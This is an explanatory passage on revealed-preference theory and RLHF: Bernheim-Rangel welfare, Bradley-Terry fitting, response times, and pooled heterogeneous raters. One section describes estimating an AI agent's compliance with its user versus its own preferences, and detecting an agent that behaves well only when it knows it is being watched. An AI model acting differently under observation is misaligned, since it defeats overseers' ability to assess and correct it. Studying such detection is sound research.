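People's choices also depend on features that seem irrelevant to what they get, such as which option is the default or comes first in a list. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call these features ancillary conditions. They define welfare by the choices that don't conflict, rather than looking for the true preference behind those that do. Option x is better than y, written xP*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition that counts.

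Suppose a canteen app offers soup, salad and a stale sandwich. A customer picks the soup or the salad, whichever is listed first, and never the sandwich. By this rule, soup and salad are both better than the sandwich, and neither is better than the other. An assistant ordering lunch for the customer can rule out the sandwich but has no guidance on choosing between soup and salad.

If people choose something from every finite menu, the relation P* contains no cycles, however erratic the choices are, so every finite menu has at least one option that no other beats. P* is also the most discriminating relation that never ranks one option above another that the person would choose from a menu that contains both.

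Its weakness is that it often gives no answer. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper who takes strawberry jam when offered it with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when offered thirty. Strawberry jam and taking nothing then both count as best among the thirty. More data can make this worse, because observing the person under a new ancillary condition can reveal a new conflict and remove a ranking, but can never add one. For most other targets in this subject, a new kind of data can only narrow the possibilities.

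A more damaging objection is that P* can be wrong about someone who overlooks options. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example, adapted here to breakfast cereals. A shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. Cornflakes and oats go there whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too large to share the aisle, and granola gets whatever space is left. The shopper never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, and buys cornflakes when those are the only two. P* therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, even though the shopper prefers muesli.

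The limited-attention model gets the order right from the same shopper's choices. With all four in stock, the shopper buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, the shopper switches to muesli, which reveals a preference for oats over cornflakes. When the oats sell out too, the shopper switches to granola, which reveals a preference for muesli over oats. The shopper therefore prefers muesli to cornflakes.

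Bernheim and Rangel propose handling such cases by leaving out choices that people make while mistaken about their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors wanted to be hit. But deciding which choices to leave out takes evidence from outside the choices, such as a test of what the person knew or could see. Someone would have to find out, for example, that the shopper never visits the second aisle.

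Asking people which of their choices should count runs into the same problem. Suppose someone plans on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, then takes cake when Tuesday comes. If we ask them on Monday which choice to respect, we get another Monday choice, also made a day before the cake is available. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices about choices have no special authority, and that appealing to still higher-level choices would never end.

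Some economists would rather measure well-being directly. In a later defence of the approach, Bernheim replies that direct measurement has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. For a developer, the disagreement is about what the assistant should target. P* is a reasonable target if the assistant should avoid overriding its user, but a poor one if its job is to point out what the user has missed.

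### Whose preferences an AI agent follows

When an AI agent does the choosing, its choices may reflect the user's preferences, some other tendency of the system, or both. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when choice data can separate the two. The model uses the Luce rule, under which the chance of choosing an option is its score divided by the total score of the menu. (This is softmax choice, with each score equal to the exponential of β times the reward.) The agent's chance of choosing x from menu S is

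ρ_AI(x, S) = α u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) v(x)/v(S)

where u holds the user's scores, v holds the AI's own, and u(S) and v(S) are their totals over the menu. The number α is the agent's compliance, the probability that it follows the user on any occasion. Alignment is a separate matter, the similarity between u and v.

In Suleymanov's example, the agent chooses among three options. The analyst sees the rows for the user and the agent and wants to find the AI's own tendencies.

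| | A, B, C offered: share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Only A, B offered: share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent, as observed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |
| AI's own tendencies | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under a single Luce rule, the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B is the same in every menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The user's choices satisfy IIA, with a ratio of 3 to 2, but the agent's violate it, because their ratio is 1 to 1 when C is on offer and 7 to 8 when it isn't. The ratio shifts because the agent makes some choices for itself and others on the user's behalf. C is the agent's own favourite, so adding it draws away half of the choices the agent makes for itself but only a sixth of those it makes for the user. Most of the remaining choices between A and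 B are therefore made for the user, who prefers A.

Suleymanov turns the shift into a formula for α. Write S for the full menu and T for the menu of A and B. Then α is N/D, where

N = ρ_AI(A, S)ρ_AI(B, T) − ρ_AI(B, S)ρ_AI(A, T)

D = ρ_AI(A, S)ρ_H(B, T) + ρ_H(A, S)ρ_AI(B, T) − ρ_AI(B, S)ρ_H(A, T) − ρ_H(B, S)ρ_AI(A, T)

and ρ_H stands for the user's choice frequencies. Here N = 1/45 and D = 2/45, so α = ½. Subtracting half of the user's frequencies from the agent's and doubling the result gives the last row of the table. The AI's own order of preference is the exact opposite of the user's.

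The formula needs accurate frequencies. Just showing that the agent violates IIA in this example, by two standard errors, would take about 2,250 choices from each menu. Collecting that many is practical with an AI agent but not with a person. Suleymanov notes that in a laboratory the analyst can use a made-up user whose choices follow the Luce rule.

If the agent's choice frequencies match the user's exactly, the method cannot distinguish an agent that shares the user's preferences from one that has different preferences but always defers. The distinction matters when a planned change to the agent might reduce its compliance, because a small drop would do little harm if the agent shares the user's preferences but possibly a lot if it doesn't.

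Outside the laboratory, the analyst may see only the agent's choices. Swapping u with v and α with 1 − α then leaves every prediction unchanged. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options and a violation of IIA, the data almost always identify the two sets of scores and their weights, but not which set belongs to the user. In a second example with four options, one set of scores is 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a weight of ¾, and the other is 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, with a weight of ¼. The analyst knows that the agent and the user disagree sharply, but can't tell whether the agent mostly obeys the user.

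Assuming that α is above ½ would show which set of scores is the user's, but it also assumes that the agent is mostly obedient, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. It would be better to collect a few of the user's own choices. Offered only the first and last options, the user would choose the last five times in six if the first set of scores is theirs, and once in six if the second is. Three matching choices would favour one labelling by 125 to 1. Even a million more of the agent's choices would not change the odds.

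Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in the field, to detect an agent that behaves well only when it knows someone is watching. This comparison would need the labels too, because without them a compliance of 0.9 in the field can't be distinguished from 0.1. Scores recovered in the laboratory could supply the labels if the user and the AI have the same scores in both settings.

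The paper is theoretical and assumes that the user satisfies IIA. Real people often violate it, as the hotel guest did. An agent that copied such a person perfectly would violate it too, and an analyst who saw only the agent's choices could mistake faithful copying for a hidden second set of preferences. The analyst could catch this mistake by offering the user the same menus.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues study actual language models, without a separate user. They ask a model how likely each outcome is and what it would decide, then look for the costs that best explain its decisions. As with the commuter's stated forecast, the estimates are reliable only if the model acts on the probabilities it states.

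## What pairwise comparisons reveal about order and strength of preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to teach a language model what people want. Raters see a prompt and two answers and choose the better answer. A developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

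Choices from budgets revealed at most an order of preference. Comparisons can reveal more, because a rater who sees the same two answers again may not pick the same one. Suppose for now that there is one rater, or several with the same values.

### What comparison data contain

With unlimited comparisons, a developer learns one number for each pair of answers to a prompt, the probability that the first beats the second. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from these probabilities instead of assuming that each answer has a score. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the probabilities exactly when every answer y has a positive number h(y) such that

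(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair in the data. The score of y is then the logarithm of h(y). If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case. A must then beat C by 2.7 × 2.7 = 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time.

Data always meet this condition if the winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently. A developer can produce such data without human raters by taking winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. Bradley-Terry scores then fit perfectly, but they measure only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give each answer. An answer that makes up 6% of the strong model's output and 2% of the weak model's gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. So a perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what a rater values. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that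 the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly when each winner is an edited version of its loser, as when an expert corrects a bad answer.

If no scores reproduce the probabilities, a developer who fits them anyway will still get a result. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it is the set of scores whose predictions come closest to the true probabilities on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. (They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

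How often a developer has each pair compared can determine which answer gets the highest score, even if the rater's preferences stay the same. Suppose a different quality stands out in each pair, so that the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. A gets the highest score if the data include few comparisons of C with A, and B gets it if they include few comparisons of A with B.

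More data don't correct the error that comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a rater who doesn't follow it. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one rater whose choices followed the model and another whose choices didn't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first rater, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The fitted scores approached the same values for both raters.

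*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that, even when the model is right, the data identify score differences only between options connected by a chain of comparisons. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparisons link one prompt to another, and the scores for each prompt can shift by a separate constant. This is harmless for a system that only has to choose among answers to a given prompt.

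### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

Chess ratings show why errors can be informative. If the stronger player always won, the results of a thousand tournaments would give only a ranking. But weaker players sometimes win, more often against opponents who are only slightly better, so the win rates also show how far apart the players are.

A rater's errors can also reveal the strength of a preference. Suppose the rater perceives the true gap between two answers plus a random error. The better answer loses only when the error is large enough to reverse the gap, so a developer who knows how large such errors tend to be can infer the gap from the win rate. Without errors, the better answer would win every time, whether the gap was 1 or 100.

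Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how much this adds when raters compare recordings of behaviour. In the table, softmax errors are errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β.

| What the rater compares | Errors | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Any pieces of behaviour, including single steps and an empty recording | Softmax | Only the rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
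| Whole courses of behaviour from a starting state | Softmax | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Any pieces of behaviour | None | The scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible transitions. In some environments, also other changes that keep single-step rewards in the same order and zero rewards at zero |
| Whole courses of behaviour | None | At least the scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable transitions |
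| Gambles over whole courses of behaviour | None | Exactly the scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable transitions |

Choices involving gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in preference without relying on errors in those choices. The traveller's choice between the plane and the waiting list was an example.

Comparisons can also distinguish two rewards that demonstrations could not. The first is 0 for every attempt at the sticking door, and the second is −1 when the door opens and 9 when it sticks. A rater can compare a recording of the door opening with a recording of it sticking. The two recordings are equally good under the first reward and ten points apart under the second. This works only if some recording shows the door sticking.

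### How much depends on the assumed noise

Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the errors. The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic errors, but normally distributed errors are just as plausible and give nearly the same predictions. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, logistic errors imply that A beats C about 88% of the time, and normal errors imply about 89%. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of A and C to have an 80% chance of telling these apart at the 5% significance level. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that raters typically see each pair only once in large RLHF data sets.

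This small difference can matter when a developer extrapolates to strong preferences. Suppose that a training run can either correct an error on one prompt or polish the answers to six others. Raters favour the corrected answer 99.9% of the time and each polished answer 73% of the time. Under logistic errors, the correction is worth 6.9 and the six polished answers are worth 6.0 together, so the developer should make the correction. Under normal errors, the correction is worth 3.1 and the polished answers 3.7, so the developer should polish. (The two scales have different units, but only the comparison within each scale matters.)

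A developer can also learn the shape of the errors from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes replacing the logistic curve with any rising curve that fits the comparisons well. The same curve must still apply to every pair, which fails if a rater is more careful with some pairs than others. If the same curve does apply, a higher win rate always means a larger gap, so the win rates put all the gaps in order. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, this order can be enough to determine the scores up to their scale and an additive constant.

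Without any assumption about errors, comparisons don't even reveal the order of a person's preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove this in *Time Will Tell* and give an example in which the majority choice is misleading. A person repeatedly chooses between a sure dollar and a ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of $20. Their taste for risk varies, and they take the dollar 60% of the time. They value the ticket at most 0.83 less than the dollar when they are cautious, but up to 2.31 more when they are bold. On average, they value the ticket 0.05 more than the dollar. An economist who assumed symmetric errors, whether logistic or normal, would conclude that they prefer the dollar.

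### A medical error against better style

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a theorem about the choice between correcting one answer and slightly improving several others, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another writes slightly better answers to two other prompts. The first improvement is worth 100 and the others 0.2 each, so the first model is far better. But the second model wins on two of the three prompts, and a record of wins and losses doesn't include the size of each improvement.

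Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns data that record, without errors, which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They prove that no algorithm can use such data to pick the most preferred model for every set of candidates and every possible preference. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with the first model better on one prompt and the second model better on the other. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must pick the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. The two developers' preferences are a witness pair.

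These trade-offs occur in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended up higher than at the start.

The theorem assumes that each label correctly records which answer is better, so it does not contradict the results on noisy choices. If raters made Bradley-Terry errors with a constant β, unlimited comparisons would reveal the gaps on every prompt in the same units, and the developer could add them up. The practical question is whether real raters' error rates depend on the size of the gap in the same way on every prompt.

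Whitfill and Slocum give three reasons to doubt that win rates reveal how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. The most convincing is that raters would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The two improvements would then get similar scores, even though the second matters far more. Unlimited data would not help, because how often raters make mistakes depends on how easily they can recognize the better answer, which need not match how much the difference matters.

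A single comparison of two answers cannot reveal the win rate for that pair, but a reward model pools information from similar pairs, so it can learn win rates for types of answer if it generalizes well.

Finally, when labellers were asked to put a value on improvements, their values were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the errors in judging each pair are logistic but allows the true gaps to vary across pairs in any way.

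The theorem covers only data from comparisons within a prompt, so it also leaves open the option of asking for comparisons across prompts. For example, a developer could ask raters to choose between correcting the medical answer and making both stylistic improvements. Raters would still only say which is better, but their answer would settle this trade-off. The developer could also offer a gamble. If a rater who maximizes expected value is indifferent between a sure stylistic improvement and a 0.2% chance of correcting the medical error, they must value the correction 500 times as much.

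### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from chatbot conversations. Replacing the meaningless output "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing an explanation of the nuclear family with a slightly more formal and informative one was valued at 0.13. The labellers estimated that naming an amount made each comparison take 6–10% longer.

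The method fits a reward function r by minimizing the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the stated value of replacing answer y with answer y′ on prompt x. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of answers, maximizing the average fitted reward gives the most preferred model. They also adapted DPO in the same way, so that the language model learns from the amounts directly.

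The adapted method predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than that of ordinary DPO trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain information that ordinary DPO did not extract from the choices, but the test doesn't check whether the amounts measure importance correctly, because it treats them as the truth.

The other tests compare the resulting models:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on willingness to pay |
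|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the labeller prefers overall (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred model when the methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gives the preferred answer on new prompts | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Gives the preferred answer, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Gives the preferred answer when the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
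| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows bear most directly on the theorem. The candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Their answers provide a check that doesn't depend on money. The next three rows show the trade-off that the theorem predicts. Training on the amounts hardly changed how often the model gave the preferred answer, but it improved the answers that labellers valued most and worsened style.

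In another experiment with simulated preferences, the adapted method achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. But it received the exact difference in reward for every pair, whereas the amounts human labellers give contain errors. The result therefore shows how much perfect information about strength of preference would help.

Willingness to pay has a choice model of its own. It assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeller however much they have already offered. If someone can't imagine paying more than $50 for any answer, a fatal medical error will seem at most 50 times as important as a $1 spelling correction. The labellers also stated amounts without paying them, so they had no financial reason to be accurate. And they can only value what they notice. Someone who doesn't recognize the medical error will offer nothing to have it corrected. (Whitfill and Slocum also divide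 each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which treats everyone's values as equally spread out.)

A few questions about packages of improvements could test whether the amounts a labeller offers add up as the method requires. A labeller who offers $5 for one improvement and $1 for each of several others should prefer the first to any four of the others combined. If the labeller chooses the four, the amounts do not add up.

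### Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions

The results of Skalse and colleagues assume that raters prefer the recording with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people may instead judge the quality of the decisions. Its example compares two short recordings of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but hasn't hit anything yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher reward so far because the scrape carries a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

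Knox and colleagues model such judgments by regret, the expected reward that a person gives up by not acting optimally. The regret of a recording is the sum of the shortfalls of its actions, or the advantages from the door example with their signs reversed. The preference model is then

P(recording 1 preferred to recording 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret₂ − regret₁]))

so the rater tends to prefer the recording with less regret.

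Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions matters most when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if the prize is 9. A rater who judges outcomes without error ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so the comparisons don't show which action is better. A rater who judges decisions prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky one wins.

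Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons contain errors. Comparisons based on outcomes can fail to identify them, even with Bradley-Terry errors, if a task can end early. For instance, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between recordings of equal length unchanged, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

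This result does not cover one drawback of regret, which is that it depends only on the advantages. Comparisons based on regret, like demonstrations, therefore cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, and they do not show what to do once the door jams.

A developer who misunderstands what the raters are judging will also learn the wrong reward. If raters judge decisions and the developer thinks they are judging outcomes, the fitted reward for each action will be its advantage, up to a constant. In the example of the hall and the study, that is the short-sighted reward, and an assistant that maximizes it will keep pushing a jammed door.

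Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by collecting 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched short recordings of a delivery van on a grid. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the outcome model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to assigning people's actual answers typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted answers better, but only modestly, and with enough comparisons both models led to nearly optimal driving. Each of the van's moves had a fixed result, so the experiment shows that people care where the van starts and ends up, but it doesn't test whether they overlook bad luck.

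Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the result or the decision, and that training or the design of the form can influence which they judge. A developer can therefore reduce the uncertainty by telling raters which to judge.

### Response times as evidence of strength

People usually choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to replace assumptions about errors. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p, which is above one-half. Let F_x(t) be the share of choices of x that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

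(1 − p)F_y(t) ≤ pF_x(t) for every t

then x is at least as good as y, whatever the distribution of errors. In words, x must have at least as many wins as y under every possible time limit. The proof assumes only that larger gaps in momentary value lead to faster choices, and does not require the exact relation between gap and time.

In the example of the ticket and the dollar, this test prevents the mistake. About half of the ticket choices are faster than the fastest dollar choice, because the person sometimes likes the ticket very much and never dislikes it as strongly. The ticket is ahead under a short time limit but the dollar is ahead overall, so the condition fails and the economist draws no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test recovers every preference correctly when the errors are symmetric, so its caution doesn't cause it to miss any preferences in that case.

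With symmetric errors, response times can also reveal preferences between options that a person has never compared. If someone chooses z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then y is further below z than x is, so the person prefers x to y. The right measure of speed is the time within which a share (1 − p)/p of z's wins occur, where p is the proportion of comparisons z wins, rather than the average time. If z beats x 80% of the time, for example, this is the time within which the fastest quarter of z's wins occur.

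Machine-learning researchers make stronger assumptions to get exact strengths. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up over time with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. The gap in reward sets the average speed. If the threshold is 1, then

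gap = (average choice) / (average decision time)

where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. For a gap of 3, the person picks the worse option about once in 400 choices and takes 0.33 units of time on average. For a gap of 6, errors fall to about one in 160,000 and the average time to 0.17. No practical number of choices would separate these gaps, but the halved time would be easy to detect. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add most to choices when preferences are strong.

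Response times measure how easily raters can tell two answers apart, which also determines how often they choose wrongly. Response times therefore may not resolve the objection that win rates look alike for spelling mistakes and medical errors. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need a minute to recognize dangerous advice, so ranking by response time could make the spelling correction seem more important.

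The time people need to take in the options is a further complication. Sawarni and colleagues point out that this time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. They designed their method so that small errors in the assumed time have little effect on the result, and tested it on simulated and partly simulated data, including comparisons of images.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by using only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. In simulations, their method needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. But response times were of little use when 227 crowdworkers compared real language-model answers. The workers had also filled in reasons and other ratings for each pair, which probably hid any link between response time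 and strength of preference.

Asking the workers whether each preference was slight or clear did little better, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. The most useful signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair, which raised the score by 3.0 points. But agreement measures strength of preference only if the four people share values and differ by chance. If they don't, an even split could mean two of them strongly prefer one answer and two strongly prefer the other.

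## What disagreement between raters reveals

So far the answers have come from one person, or from several people with the same values. Preference data sets usually pool the answers of many people, and the reward model gets no information about who gave which answer. If those people want different things, pooling their answers can make it hard to tell which option is best for the group.

### Equal votes and unequal stakes

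Suppose 60% of an assistant's users prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 3. B has the higher average score, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the 60% instead prefer A by 3 points and the 40% prefer B by 1, A has the higher average score, by 1.4. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes in both cases. The two populations are therefore a witness pair for a developer who wants the answer with the highest average score.

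The previous section explained how one rater's errors can reveal the strength of a preference. Errors don't solve the problem for a group. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and compare two populations:

- Everyone prefers A by 0.2, so everyone picks it 55% of the time.
- Three-quarters of people prefer A by 1 and pick it 73% of the time. The rest prefer B by 4.6 and pick A 1% of the time.

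In the second population, A wins 0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 1% = 55% of comparisons, just as in the first. But B is now better by 0.4 on average.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If there are at least two answers and two types of people, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can reliably do better than guessing at ranking the answers by average reward. The theorem covers every continuous choice model, so a more accurate model of people's errors would not help. One of the proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's scores by 100 and adds indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total. The average scores stay the same, but 99% of the votes are now coin flips. With larger multipliers, the votes get as close to 50/50 as we like, whichever answer has the highest average.

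A developer might replace the average with another target, such as the answer that is best for the worst-off group. Comparisons can't support that target either, because adding ten points to all of one group's scores fits the data just as well but may change which group is worst off. The same ten points raise every answer's average equally, so they don't change which answer has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores have this property. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally, though they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

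Averaging raters' scores also assumes that a one-point difference means the same for everyone. With Bradley-Terry scores, a careless rater seems to have weaker preferences than a careful one with the same values, even if we know who gave each answer.

### What training on pooled answers optimises

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns from such data. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits most users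 slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

Standard Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to other ways of choosing the pairs. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

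With only two answers, the Borda count favours whichever gets more votes. With three or more, it can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
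| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score and the highest Borda count. The margin is small here because the raters make errors. Without errors, medium summaries would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, as it did for the single rater who didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In another of their examples, half the population scores three answers 6, 1 and 4, and the other half scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. Training ranks it above the first answer if the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below the first at 4%.

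To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a score for each option in each political group, then varied the mix of alternatives. The Borda order changed for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score, but the option just above it had the highest Borda count, even though it was no group's first choice. Pew did not ask people to compare options in pairs, so the scores come from an assumed choice model, and the figures are only a rough guide to chatbot data.

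*The Sign Estimator* (2026) likewise finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes an alternative. The impossibility theorem still applies to any method that uses only anonymous comparisons, so such a method needs further assumptions about the population to recover the average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues handle hidden context by estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken answers, in which a chatbot has been tricked into complying with a harmful request. But a wide spread alone doesn't show why the scores vary, because their framework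 also counts one person's random errors as hidden context.

They also show that raters can have an incentive to misreport. For instance, a rater in group 1 of the table could help long summaries by claiming to prefer short ones to medium ones. A developer who treats such answers as sincere has the wrong choice model, whatever the sample size.

### Linking answers to one person

The two populations described earlier both pick A 55% of the time, so no number of anonymous answers can tell them apart. The developer can separate them by asking each person the same question twice and keeping the two answers linked. In the population where everyone slightly prefers A, about 30% of people (0.55²) pick A both times. In the divided population, about 40% do (0.75 × 0.73² + 0.25 × 0.01²).

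Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much the difference in reward between two options varies across people. They then adjust DPO for that variation. In a small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured compromises, while the adjusted version favoured the options with the highest average reward.

The adjustment is an approximation, and it can make the estimate less accurate. In the divided population above, it would raise the estimated gap from 0.2 to about 0.34 in favour of A, although B is better by 0.4. Two answers per person show how widely people differ, but they don't show that the minority has the stronger preferences. With many answers from each person, the developer could estimate each person's gap and average them, provided β is the same for everyone.

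Another option is to have every group label every pair. Suppose two equally large groups do this, and one prefers A by 1 while the other prefers B by 3. If one rater from each group labels the pair, both pick A in 3.5% of cases and both pick B in 25.6%. The ratio of these numbers is e⁻², and −2 is the sum of the two gaps, 1 − 3. Halving that sum gives the average gap, so we can infer from the unanimous labels that B is better by 1 on average.

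This method discards the other 71% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which skip the reward model, can't avoid this loss. With more than three groups, any such method that is guaranteed to find the best policy given enough data must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. A developer can avoid the loss by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores, but this takes more computation and storage.

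A test of unanimous labels on Llama-3-8B used three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. With these labels, agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. Each pair's label came from redrawing the three groups' answers until all three matched. The comparison therefore leaves out the cost of the discarded labels, which would be high with human raters.

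Ranking three or more answers links several comparisons to the same person. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Anonymous comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these populations, but anonymous rankings can, because B never comes first in the divided one. The difference matters to a developer who can offer two versions of a product, because the divided population should get A and C.

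*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) turns this into an identification result. In its model of a population with varied preferences, two-way comparisons are not enough to identify how preferences vary, but richer answers such as rankings can be. The result depends on a model of how each person ranks. Without one, the two opposite rankings might come from people who all change their rankings with their mood.

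### Three explanations of an even split

A model of varied preferences assumes that people differ in a stable way. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask whether the data can show that they do. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. They may all be undecided and lean either way each time they are asked. Half of them may always prefer A and half always B. Or none of them may have a preference, and they chose only because the form required an answer.

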